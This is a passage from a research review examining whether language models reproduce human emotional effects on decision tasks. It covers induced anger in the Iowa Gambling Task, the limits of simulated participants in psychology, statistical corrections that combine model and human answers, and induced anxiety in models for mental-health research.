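A language model needs a way to track earlier draws, and the method can affect how well it learns. Ho and colleagues compared three designs. The Query agent gets a full list of past draws and results before each choice. The ReAct agent writes a short piece of reasoning before each choice, which stays in the conversation. The Reflexion agent keeps a brief strategy note, which it revises after looking at the last three draws. Without induced emotion, Reflexion's learning curve was the closest to people's.

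The game also came in three versions, which presented the decks as treasure chests, investments or experimental treatments for a patient. The main results come from the treasure chest version. Each combination of model, agent and emotion had 18 runs, with the same payoffs in the angry and neutral conditions. Models tended to favour certain letters on their first draw, so the researchers varied which letters marked the good decks.

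### The average effect of anger

The table shows average scores in the second block, with the neutral condition before the arrow and anger after it.

| Model | Query | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.8 → 8.8 | 4.1 → 6.1 | 12.2 → 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −2.9 → −3.1 | 3.6 → 1.9 | 7.2 → 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.7 → −8.6 | 0.0 → 0.4 | 1.8 → 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.7 → −5.2 | −0.6 → −3.8 | 3.6 → 2.0 |

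None of these differences is statistically significant. Ho and colleagues also compared scores in the first block, scores over both blocks and profits. Only two of the 48 comparisons were significant, about as many as chance would produce. They conclude that, unlike in people, induced emotion does not significantly change how models learn on average.

They also describe the differences as inconsistent in direction, but anger lowered the second-block score in nine of the twelve settings, including all four with Reflexion. On average, the score fell by about 1.5 points, or slightly less than one draw in 20. This could still be chance. A single analysis of all 216 pairs of runs would be more likely to detect a small general effect than twelve separate tests of 18 pairs.

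### Where anger made a difference

The researchers then looked for effects of anger that the averages might hide. With gpt-oss-20b and Reflexion, neutral runs that began badly tended to recover in the second block, while angry runs tended to keep drawing from the bad decks. Qwen3-4B showed this pattern weakly, and the other two models did not show it clearly.

Anger also changed how widely some models explored. With the Query agent, both Qwen models tried fewer decks in the first ten draws under induced anger (by about 0.85 standard deviations). Qwen2.5-7B also reached its first run of three draws from the same deck about 11 draws sooner, while gpt-oss-20b reached it later. None of these changes reliably led to better or worse choices in the second block.

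Ho and colleagues interpret the failure to recover as reduced sensitivity to penalties. To investigate, they fitted a formula in which the probability of choosing a deck is proportional to

exp(βμ + γσ),

where μ is the deck's average result so far, after penalties, and σ is 1/√(n + 1) for a deck the model has already drawn from n times. A high β means that the model favours decks that have paid well, and a high γ means that it favours decks it has rarely tried. In gpt-oss-20b with Reflexion, anger seemed to lower β in draws 21 to 30 and raise γ in draws 21 to 40. The lower β fits their interpretation, but μ combines gains and penalties, so the model could have become less sensitive to either. The higher γ means more interest in unfamiliar decks, which is hard to square with the idea that anger makes a model stick to its early choices.

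Dora, Sullivan-Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Alcohol intoxication and negative mood similarly affect reward learning*, used a better method for separating gains from penalties. In their model of human players, each result changes what the player expects from a deck:

new expectation = old expectation + A × (result − old expectation).

The learning rate A has one value for gains and another for losses. Among sober participants, a negative mood was associated with a higher average rate for gains (0.31, compared with 0.17 in a neutral mood) and almost the same rate for losses (0.10 and 0.09). A player who expects nothing from a deck and then wins $100 would next expect about $31 in a negative mood and $17 in a neutral one. A lower learning rate for losses in the same analysis of the angry models would support the claim about penalties. The claim would also need new runs, because the researchers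 found these patterns by searching many settings after the main result was null.

### Did the anger fade?

The emotional scene may have lost its influence, which would explain the null result. It appeared once, and the model then read more than 200 words of instructions before its first draw and a growing record of results after that. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained classifiers to identify the emotion in a user's message from the internal activity of two small models as they replied. The signal weakened over about 400 tokens, which would cover only the first part of a 100-draw game. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly. But a model can look back at the scene whenever it becomes relevant, as Sofroniew and colleagues pointed out when they found no lasting mood in Claude.

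The timing of the effects only partly supports this explanation. Exploration changed in the first ten draws, as expected if the scene's influence fades, but gpt-oss-20b's failure to recover appeared after draw 20. If that effect is real, either the scene still had some influence or the anger had already shaped the strategy in Reflexion's notes.

Emotion that the game itself causes may last longer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, had four OpenAI models make 90 gambles and rate their happiness every two or three rounds. They estimated γ, here a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly past results stop affecting the rating. A result from three rounds ago counts for γ³ as much as the latest one, or 13% if γ is 0.5 and 73% if it is 0.9. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a higher γ than the 747 people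 in the comparison group, so past results affected the models' ratings for longer. This may partly reflect the models' tendency, observed by Marks and Vollberg, to keep new ratings consistent with earlier ones.

Researchers can also build persistence into a model. *Sentipolis* (2026) stores an emotional state that fades gradually, to correct what it calls "emotional amnesia", in which simulated people are no more irritable after an insult than before. Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, instead saved a model's emotional activity during an experience and partly restored it when a similar situation came up. The model, Gemma 3 1B, made good choices 52% of the time when the prompt described its past experiences and 80% when it also received the emotional signal. The signal alone had no significant effect. If larger models behave the same way, an emotion might matter little at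 the start of the card game, before the model has gained any knowledge from playing, and matter more later. By then, a scene shown only once may have lost its influence.

### Weak learners and too few runs

The models had between about 4 and 20 billion parameters, and some barely learned the game. In five of the twelve settings, the neutral second-block score was zero or below, meaning the model had no overall preference for the good decks, so there was little or no learning for anger to disrupt. Qwen2.5-7B with ReAct scored exactly zero in both blocks of every neutral run, as it would if it just cycled through the four decks.

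Larger models may not solve this problem. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that language models outperformed people on the Iowa Gambling Task without any induced emotion. If a model identifies the good decks after a few draws, emotion can't change its score much. The game would have to be hard enough that the model is still uncertain in the second block.

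The small number of runs is a more certain weakness. Ho and colleagues calculated the smallest difference their tests could detect 80% of the time. Reflexion learned most like people, but its tests were the least able to detect an effect of human size. Its smallest detectable difference was between 6.1 and 8.0 points, depending on the model, while happy and sad human players differed by about 5. These figures mostly match the first block, where de Vries and colleagues expected no effect. For the second block, the published differences and p-values imply figures of about 8 to 16 points.

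Such an effect may be too much to expect. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that fixed emotional openings usually changed models' accuracy only slightly on average, though the effect varied by task, model and emotion.

### An unreliable human standard

The claim that models differ from people also assumes that the human effect is real. De Vries and colleagues compared happy people with sad ones and had no neutral group, but the tests on models compared anger with neutral. A difference between happiness and sadness is weak evidence of what anger should do. The human experiments were also small. The *Muppet Show* study had 52 people in total, but an experiment needs about 43 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in that study.

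Later results vary in direction and timing. In the computerized experiment by de Vries and colleagues, sad players did better than happy ones in the last block. Buelow, Okdie and Blaine (2013), in *Seeing the forest through the trees*, also found that late in the game, students put in a negative mood drew more from deck C, one of the good decks, than those put in a positive mood. Dora and colleagues found the opposite among 160 regular drinkers, half of whom had just been given alcohol. Negative mood reduced good draws in the last 60 by an estimated 4.8, with a plausible range from a reduction of 9.7 to no effect.

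The evidence on anger is no clearer. In *Manipulating Anger Does Not Affect Risky Decision Making*, Cayton, Runyon and colleagues tried to make some of their 235 students angry and others sad or afraid, and found no effect on the card game. But their attempts to induce anger barely worked, so the experiment was a weak test. They cite earlier work by Bagneux and colleagues in which angry people did better than frightened people. This fits the appraisal-tendency framework, since anger goes with certainty. The title of that earlier paper, *Incidental emotions associated with uncertainty appraisals impair decisions*, attributes the worse decisions to emotions that involve uncertainty. Because it isn't settled how anger affects people on this task, the null result in models cannot show that they differ from people.

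### Telling the explanations apart

One experiment could test these explanations together. Some runs would show the model an emotional scene once at the start, others would repeat it every ten draws, and control runs would use neutral text on the same schedules. If the scene's influence fades, repeating it should strengthen the effect. In open models, researchers could also measure the anger vector before each draw, or steer with it throughout and compare the results with those from steering with random vectors. To test whether size matters, they could compare models of several sizes from the same family, using only models that learn the game under neutral conditions.

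The number of runs needed is roughly

n = (2.8s/D)²,

where D is the difference to detect and s is the standard deviation of the difference between paired runs. For a 5-point difference in the second block with Reflexion, the published results imply about 45 pairs for gpt-oss-20b and 170 for Qwen3-4B. Detecting a change of a single draw, or 2 points, would take about 270 and 1,000 pairs. This is feasible for models that can run on one computer.

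People would need to play the same game after reading the same happy, sad, angry and neutral scenes, with the second-block score chosen in advance as the main outcome. If the scenes changed people's scores but not those of models that had learned the game, even with repeated scenes and enough runs, the models would be poor stand-ins for emotional people on this task. If people's scores did not change either, the models' null result would count as a match.

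## When model answers can stand in for human data

Researchers would need a new experiment on people to find out whether models play the card game as emotional people do. If every study with simulated participants needed such an experiment, simulation would save little time or money. Researchers disagree about whether a model that matches people in old experiments will also match them in new ones, and how often they need new human data depends largely on the answer.

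### The case for simulated participants

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) accept that results so far have been limited but argue that the remaining problems are solvable. Their strongest evidence is a test by Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 predicted the effects found in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.91 after an adjustment for measurement error. (Anthis and colleagues call this 91% of the variation, but a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to about 83%.) Members of the public who made the same predictions scored 0.84. Accuracy rose steeply as models improved, from −0.09 and 0.25 for two versions of GPT-3 to 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4.

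Models can also imitate particular people. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for one to two hours each and put each transcript in a model's prompt. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, a score of 85% means the simulation gets 68% of that person's answers right (0.85 × 80%).

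A third approach is to train a model on data from psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues made Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. It predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models, and its developers say it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

Anthis and colleagues see five problems with using model answers in place of human data. Models give answers that are too uniform, misrepresent some groups, and are skewed toward pleasing the user. They may also reach human-like answers through processes unlike those people use, and may fail on unfamiliar questions. The first three problems have practical remedies, such as adding interviews to the prompt, undoing some of the post-training, or asking the model to predict people's answers as an expert would instead of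 playing a participant. Most studies have tried only a few of these, so their results may understate what models can do. Human data have faults too, since people skip surveys and give answers that make them look good.

This is good evidence for using models to forecast experimental results. It is weaker evidence for replacing experiments with models, because Hewitt and colleagues did not report how accurately GPT-4 predicted the results that people found hard to predict. Anthis and colleagues themselves point out that those results are the most worth testing by experiment.

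### The case against

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that a model's success on old experiments is poor evidence that it will succeed on new ones. A language model learns from text, so it should do well on wording that resembles its training data. But two descriptions can share almost every word and mean very different things. A new experiment usually involves a situation that the training data don't cover, and the researchers expect models to fail there.

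They also draw on two earlier arguments. The first is a mathematical proof that no feasible method can use observations alone to find a model that responds like people to every possible input. This rules out a perfect simulation of people, but a researcher only needs the model to match people in the study at hand. The second, which is harder to answer, is that even if a model were nearly always right, researchers would have to check it against people to know whether their study was an exception, and they could then use the people's answers instead.

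To test their argument, Schröder and colleagues took 30 moral scenarios from an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's ratings had correlated at 0.95 with people's. They changed a few words in each, sometimes only one letter. Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him", and a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to free rightfully convicted prisoners. Then 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both sets.

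| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. For the prisoners, people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81. Centaur's ratings changed a little over half as much as people's in response to the new wording. It did no better than the Llama model it was built from, so training on 10 million human responses had not helped with this task.

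Some of the rewordings reverse the moral point, but others are merely strange, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and people disagreed widely about how to rate them. All four models are old, and a current one may well notice the changed word. That wouldn't settle the argument, because a model can fully understand a new situation and still be wrong about how people react to it. Emotion experiments often depend on details as small as a changed word, such as whether the co-player or a stranger caused the anger.

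### Predicting a person from their other choices

Centaur's training data did not link the same person's choices across different experiments, so the model could learn what people tend to do in each task, but not whether someone who takes risks in one game also takes them in another. For *Cross-Centaur* (2026), Asano, Suganuma and colleagues collected the missing data from 601 people. Each person did tasks from two of four categories: learning from rewards, trade-offs involving risk or delay, finding patterns, and social decisions such as the Ultimatum Game.

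The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, first on Centaur's data and then on their own data. The model takes a person's choices in one task and a description of another, then predicts the person's choices in the second task one at a time. To check that it was using information about the individual, they also gave it a different person's choices, or none. The table shows the scores converted to the typical probability the model assigned to the choice the person made.

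| Type of task | Task description only | With a different person's choices | With the same person's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 44% | 45% | 46% |
| Risk and delay | 41% | 42% | 45% |
| Finding patterns | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| Social decisions | 32% | 33% | 34% |

Information about the person from the first task helped in every category, most of all with risk and delay, but only slightly. One reason may be that the model also sees the person's real choices so far in the second task, so the first task adds less.

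Cross-Centaur predicted choices better than a version of Centaur that Asano and colleagues had trained from the same small model. They did not compare it with the original Centaur, which is almost nine times as large. The advantage shrank when they left the tested task entirely out of training. Cross-Centaur then did better on nine of the twelve tasks and worse on three, one of which was a simple choice between gambles. In one of the reward-learning tasks, its predictions varied less between individuals than people's performance did.

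### Too little variety

Other studies find the same lack of variety in models without special training. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, compared 40 human sellers in an auction game with 40 simulated sellers from each of three models. In each of 60 rounds, the seller set a reserve price (the lowest price they would accept) between 0 and 100. If the highest bid reached it, the winner paid the higher of the reserve price and the second-highest bid. Otherwise the seller earned nothing.

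| | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Highest reserve price | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.3 | 100 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 80 | 33.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 75 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 60 | 34.1 |

The simulated sellers behaved quite differently from people, although they look like good substitutes if judged by profit alone. People's prices varied two to three times as much. People also kept raising their prices as the number of bidders grew, to nearly 40 with ten bidders, whereas the models' prices levelled off between 20 and 26. Each simulated seller had a real person's demographic profile, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference. In a second task, the models and people ordered newspapers before knowing the demand. The models' orders stayed close to the most profitable quantity, while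 people's fluctuated.

Feng and colleagues got more variety by showing a model the first 30 rounds of a real person's prices and asking it to continue in the same way. The distance between the model's prices and that person's fell from about 0.62 to 0.31, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. But the simulated sellers were still less varied than people, and the method needs human data from the task it is simulating.

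In *Demographic Prompting Fails to Bridge the Individual Variability Gap*, Ashcraft, Norman-Tenazas and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's emotional ratings of photographs with those of 78 people. Each person had rated the photographs for valence or arousal, and the model was told that person's age, politics, race, education and income and asked to rate the same photographs as them. The model's average ratings correlated with people's average ratings at about 0.8. For individuals, the median correlation was 0.71 for valence and only 0.44 for arousal.

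Their short paper seems to contradict itself about how much the simulated raters varied. It says that they were highly correlated with one another and that the human raters were more heterogeneous, but it then calls the simulated raters' heterogeneity "quite high relative to human responses". "Heterogeneity" is probably a slip for "homogeneity" there, because the paper's title, conclusion and graph of rater agreement all fit the first description. Demographic prompts made the simulated raters slightly more varied than prompts without demographics did, but still far less varied than people.

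More detailed profiles may even make a model's answers less accurate. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) measured how far apart different profiles were in a model's internal activity. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between the most detailed profiles was less than half that between profiles with only age and gender. When the task was to predict consumer behaviour, predictions were right 61.8% of the time with age and gender alone, compared with 50.7% with detailed profiles written by experts. These profiles were lists of traits, so the results don't rule out using the interview transcripts that Anthis and colleagues recommend, which contain a real person's own words.

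### How a study can fail with the right average

Suppose fear cuts anxious people's rate of gambling from 50% to 20% and raises everyone else's from 50% to 60%. If half the population is anxious, the average falls from 50% to 40%. A model in which every simulated participant goes from 50% to 40% matches this average exactly, although nobody in the population reacts that way. The model misses an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing (fear) depends on another (anxiety). A researcher who used it to decide whom to warn about frightening investment news would treat both groups alike, underestimating the drop in gambling among anxious people and expecting a drop among the others when their gambling would rise.

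Differences between groups can disappear in the same way. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether groups that disagree strongly also disagree when a model simulates them. Real and simulated disagreement were only weakly or even negatively correlated on opinions, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites. For GPT-4o's judgements of websites, the correlation was −0.37, so groups that disagreed more in reality tended to disagree less when simulated.

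Simulations can also easily miss rare responses. Some human sellers in the auction set a reserve price of 100, which made a sale almost impossible, while no simulated seller went above 80. A study of why sellers set prices too high to sell would have found few or no such cases among the simulated sellers. The same would apply to a study of rage if only a few people in a hundred respond to an insult by giving up a large sum.

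Low variety also misleads researchers who are planning an experiment. The number of people needed in each of two groups, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, is roughly

n = 16(s/D)²,

where D is the difference between the groups and s is the standard deviation. Suppose sadness changes the reserve price by 4 and each seller sets one price. With a standard deviation of 23, as in people, the experiment needs about 530 sellers per group. With a standard deviation of 8, as in the Claude models, it seems to need only 64. A researcher who relied on the models would run a study far too small to find the effect.

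Small differences are also more likely to reach statistical significance when answers vary too little. This may partly explain a result cited in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), from a comparison of models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Such false positives are a serious problem for research on emotion and risk, because the largest human studies find that incidental emotion has little or no effect on average.

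### Correcting the model with human answers

Researchers can use model answers without assuming they are accurate, by measuring the model's errors against answers from a small group of people and correcting for them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general method. A researcher could use it, for example, to estimate how willing people are on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, to take a risk after reading a frightening story.

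1. Recruit 100 people at random from the population of interest, show them the story and record their answers.
2. Have the model answer as each of those 100 people, without seeing their answers, and as 10,000 others from the same population.
3. Average the 10,000 answers. Suppose the result is 60.
4. For each of the 100 people, subtract the model's answer from the person's own, then average these gaps. Suppose the result is −8, meaning that the model's answers are 8 points too high on average.
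5. Add the two results: 60 − 8 = 52.

The uncertainty of this estimate comes from both averages. Its standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is

SE = √(g²/n + m²/N),

where g is the standard deviation of the gaps, m is the standard deviation of the model's answers, n is the number of people and N is the number of other model answers. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 20, the 100 people alone give a standard error of 20/√100 = 2.0. If the model's answers also have a standard deviation of 20 and the gaps have one of 12, the corrected estimate has a standard error of √(144/100 + 400/10,000) = 1.2. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 24, it is √(576/100 + 400/10,000) = 2.4, and the researcher would have done better to ignore the model.

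The average gap doesn't affect the standard error. A model that is 8 points too high for everybody is as useful as one that is exactly right, because the correction removes the error completely. What matters is how much the gap varies from person to person, which depends on how well the model predicts who will answer high and who will answer low. If r is the correlation between people's answers and the model's answers for those same people, then

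g² = h² + m² − 2rhm,

where h is the standard deviation of people's answers. When h and m are both 20, gaps with a standard deviation of 12 correspond to r = 0.82, and gaps with a standard deviation of 24 to r = 0.28. The model starts to help at about r = 0.5. A model that gives everyone the same answer has gaps with a standard deviation of 20, so the standard error stays at 2.0 and the 10,000 answers add nothing.

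The correction needs a model that can predict which people will react more strongly to the same story, and the evidence on variety suggests that models are worst at this. The most impressive correlations in this field therefore don't show whether a model can do this. GPT-4's 0.91 measures how well it predicted which experiments would have large effects, and GPT-4o's 0.71 for valence measures how well it predicted which photographs a person would like.

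Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, reduced the risk of making the estimate worse by giving the model a weight, λ (unrelated to the λ of loss aversion):

estimate = H + λ(M − M₁₀₀).

H is the average of the 100 human answers, M is the average of the 10,000 model answers, and M₁₀₀ is the average of the model's answers for the 100 people. Setting λ = 1 gives the method above, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human answers. The researcher chooses the λ that makes the standard error smallest. When r = 0.28, the best λ is about 0.28, and the standard error is 1.9 instead of the 2.4 that λ = 1 gives. When r = 0.82, the smallest standard error is just under 1.2, about the same as from 300 human answers without the model.

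### Correcting an experiment

A model may make different errors in each condition of an experiment. Suppose people reject 40% of unfair offers when neutral and 50% when angry, while the model rejects 40% when neutral and 95% when angry. A researcher who compared the model with people only in the neutral condition would find no error and conclude that anger raises rejection by 55 percentage points. Comparing them in the angry condition too would show that the model's figure is 45 points too high, and correcting for this would give the true increase of 10 points.

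Even highly accurate model answers can bias a study's results. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but the effect estimated from its labels was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This happens when the model's errors are related to what the study is comparing, as when a model exaggerates anger.

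*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies the correction to experiments that combine people with simulated participants. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes software for doing this. The software can make use of having the same simulated participant answer in both conditions, starting fresh each time, which is impossible with people. Subtracting one answer from the other cancels much of the variation between participants and makes the estimated effect more precise.

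Their software can also plan a budget. In an example with artificial data, a person costs $5, a model answer costs one cent and the researcher has $5,000. Spending it all on 1,000 people gives a standard error of 0.060. The best plan uses 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants, which lowers the standard error to 0.043. That plan spends 97% of the money on people, even though the model in the example predicts individuals well.

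Real gains have been much smaller. According to Hullman and colleagues, when Broska and colleagues added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, the result was at best as precise as 11,275 human decisions. This gain of about 13% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35 between the model's predictions and people's decisions. A study of two large social surveys, with 100 human answers each, found gains of up to 14%.

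The method also requires that the 100 people come from the same population as the simulated participants, or that the researcher can adjust for the difference. The model's answers must be independent of the human answers used to correct them. If a researcher rewrites the prompt until the model matches those 100 people, the measured gaps will be too small, and so will the correction. Using a separate group of people to improve the prompt avoids this. Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee is for large samples. With only a few people, the estimated gap may be wrong by chance, and a sample large enough to estimate it well may also be large enough to answer the question without the model.

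### Uses that need no new human data

Anthis et al. and Schröder et al. disagree about the future of simulation, but both accept it for pilot studies. Piloting a study on a model can reveal that an instruction is ambiguous, that a questionnaire skips a page or that the sums in a gamble are wrong. These checks don't require the model to react like a person, and if they turn up no problems, the researcher has lost very little.

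Researchers can also reasonably use models for some checks of emotional materials. GPT-4o's average ratings of photographs were close enough to people's to sort a large collection into roughly pleasant and unpleasant ones. But these ratings are a poor basis for making fine distinctions in arousal or judging how strongly a photograph affects a particular kind of person.

Models can also suggest hypotheses, but researchers should be careful about using them to decide which hypotheses are true. Suppose 20 out of 100 hypotheses are true, and a model finds a significant effect for 81% of the true ones and 83% of the false ones. These are the highest rates of each kind in the comparison with published experiments. The model would find effects for about 16 true hypotheses and 66 false ones, so a hypothesis with a significant effect would be no more likely to be true than one picked at random. Ranking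 hypotheses by predicted effect size may work better. In one set of simulated experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, the model got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both its mistakes were on smaller effects.

Researchers could make these forecasts more useful by publishing them before they collect human data, as Anthis and colleagues recommend, along with forecasts by human experts. Over time, this would show how well models predict different kinds of experiments, including those with surprising results.

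### Uses that need human data each time

Researchers need human data from the same experiment to draw any conclusion about how an emotion changes people's choices, estimate the size of an effect, claim that an effect is absent or compare groups. Simulation is most tempting for groups that are hard to recruit, but researchers are also least able to notice when it fails for those groups. In the comparison with published experiments, the share of main effects that models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

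A successful check of model answers in one experiment does not justify relying on them in the next. Hullman and colleagues set out two conditions under which model answers could replace human ones without correction. The model's training data must not include the experimental scenarios or others from the population the researcher wants to generalize to, and the model's errors must not change the quantity being estimated. Researchers can sometimes meet the first condition by using a model with public training data, or scenarios written after the model's training ended. They cannot confirm the second without knowing how people respond, which the experiment was meant to find out.

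A researcher who can afford only 100 volunteers should therefore assign some of them to every condition of the experiment, instead of using them to validate a model and then running the experiment on the model alone. The model can still simulate thousands of participants in the same conditions, and the correction will determine how much weight to give its answers.

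## Simulated distress in mental-health research

Recruiting volunteers for every condition of an experiment is especially hard in research on distress. A trial of a talking therapy needs patients who will keep attending for weeks or months, and ethical rules limit how much researchers can deliberately upset people. Drug developers can start with animals, but talking therapies can't be tested on them. Iraola Iribarren reports in *Could AI transform mental health research?* that talking therapies are harder to develop than drugs because neither human trials nor animal models fully capture the conditions being treated.

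Some clinicians want a language model that they can distress, treat and question as often as they like. Magdalena Wekenborg, a biopsychologist at TU Dresden, suggests in Nautilus' *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?* (2026) that such a model could reveal the risks of therapies that would be unethical to test on people. It might also predict how a patient of a certain age and gender would respond to treatment, though she says nobody has shown this yet. So far, researchers have only used one text to raise a model's reported distress and another to lower it.

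### GPT-4 after a trauma story

Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, built on an earlier method of inducing anxiety by Coda-Forno and colleagues. They gave GPT-4 the part of a standard questionnaire that measures current anxiety. This part has 20 statements, such as "I am tense", each rated from 1 to 4, so totals range from 20 to 80. In people, a total of 20–37 counts as little or no anxiety, 38–44 as moderate and 45 or more as high.

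GPT-4 averaged 30.8 when given only the questionnaire. The researchers then put a first-person account of a traumatic experience, about 300 words long, before each statement. In a third condition, they added a relaxation exercise of the same length after the account. They used five accounts and five exercises. The right-hand column below averages the published scores across the exercises.

| Traumatic account | Anxiety after the account | Anxiety after the account and an exercise |
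|---|---|---|
| Car accident | 61.6 | 40.2 |
| Ambush in an armed conflict | 65.0 | 41.8 |
| Natural disaster | 71.4 | 43.6 |
| Attack by a stranger | 63.6 | 39.2 |
| Military experience | 77.2 | 61.6 |
| Average | 67.8 | 45.3 |

(The paper gives the final average as 44.4, but this is calculated using an average for one exercise that doesn't match that exercise's individual scores.) On either figure, the exercises reversed a little over 60% of the increase and left GPT-4 well above its baseline. The result depended heavily on the texts. After the disaster or the attack, one exercise brought the score down to 31, effectively the baseline. After the military account, two exercises brought it down only to 70.

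Neutral texts had much less effect. A passage about two-chamber legislatures raised anxiety less than any of the traumatic accounts did, and a passage from a vacuum cleaner manual lowered it less than any of the exercises did. So the content of the texts mattered, not just the added text. But the study tested only one model and ran each pairing of account and exercise once.

The size of the fall in GPT-4's anxiety score is itself suspicious. *Relaxation training for anxiety*, a review of human trials, lists one in which 46 students learned relaxation and related techniques over six weeks and improved by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations on the same anxiety scale. GPT-4's score fell by more than two standard deviations after 300 words. The figures aren't really comparable, though, because GPT-4's standard deviation reflects differences between texts, not between people.

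Ben-Zion and colleagues hoped that calming a model would also make it less biased, since Coda-Forno and colleagues had linked anxious text to biased answers. But Ben-Zion's team measured only anxiety scores, not bias, and GPT-4 was one of the two models in which the earlier study found no such link. The University of Zurich's press release on the newer study, *ChatGPT on the Couch?*, nevertheless says that negative content makes ChatGPT behave in a more racist or sexist way.

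### Seven states in six models

In *Large language models as models of human psychopathology* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026), Wekenborg and colleagues used text to induce anxiety, fear, anger, disgust, sadness, worry and stress in six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama (TU Dresden, *Advancing research on the human mind*, 2026). The models rated each state from 0 to 100, and most gave higher ratings after the matching text (WBRZ, *Friday Health Report*, 2026). Wekenborg told *Nautilus* that the effects were specific, so a model given the sadness text reported sadness but not disgust or anger. The effects were strongest in GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, and smaller models were harder to influence.

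The researchers then gave the models standard instructions for a mindfulness task, such as a breathing exercise. Ratings fell much more than they did after neutral text. However, sadness, anger and disgust stayed above baseline, as the neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*.

In one test, the researchers made a model "sad" and had it complete unfinished sentences instead of asking about its feelings. The model used more negative words, as depressed people tend to, and Wekenborg says that the mindfulness task removed the effect. In people, this kind of test can reveal a mood they haven't reported. It reveals less about a language model, because negative sentences are a likely continuation of a sad passage whether or not the model has anything like a mood. A fairer test would compare the sad passage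 with one that is equally negative but not sad, such as a harsh product review.

Aceituno Cea calls the study well executed but notes that the researchers measured this bias in only one model. They also used GPT-4 to draft the prompts and ran each condition only five times, which Aceituno Cea considers too few for some of the striking percentages. Alba María Mármol Romero, who researches AI and mental health at the University of Jaén, approves of the repeated runs but warns that small changes in wording or in the order of the options can completely change a model's answers. She adds that models tend to pick up on the answers an evaluator wants. Wekenborg accepts that the models may have detected the experiment and produced the answers it seemed to call for, but argues that the change in output still matters.

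### What a falling score means

A breathing exercise calms a person partly by changing their breathing, but a language model doesn't breathe. In Ben-Zion and colleagues' experiment, the exercise was only text placed before each question, so the model had no time to practise it either. The fall in the score therefore shows that the model followed the text's account of someone calming down. GPT-4's response to the five exercises fits this explanation. The most effective exercise, which GPT-4 had written specially for chatbots, brought the average score down to 35.6. The two least effective described a sunset and a winter scene, and left the average above 50.

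Wekenborg responds to the objection that language models have no body by comparing their use to animal research. Scientists can switch off a gene in a mouse and produce something that resembles part of a psychiatric disorder, without claiming that the mouse has the disorder. Similarly, a language model might reproduce some aspects of depression and not others.

The comparison with animal experiments leaves out the main reason for trusting them, which is that mice share some of their biology with people, so a drug may work in both for the same reason. Mice also aren't exposed to claims that the drug works, whereas a language model's training data includes a lot of text about breathing exercises, most of it probably favourable. If the model's anxiety score falls after a breathing exercise, the change may only reflect the claim that the researcher wanted to test.

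Researchers could check this by separating what a therapy does from how it sounds. They could give the model a breathing exercise that ends by saying the person feels as tense as ever, and a made-up soothing procedure with no plausible benefit. They could compare both with exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear and often feel worse at first. If the model's scores depended on the tone of the text and not on the treatment's record in people, they would not be evidence of whether the treatment works.

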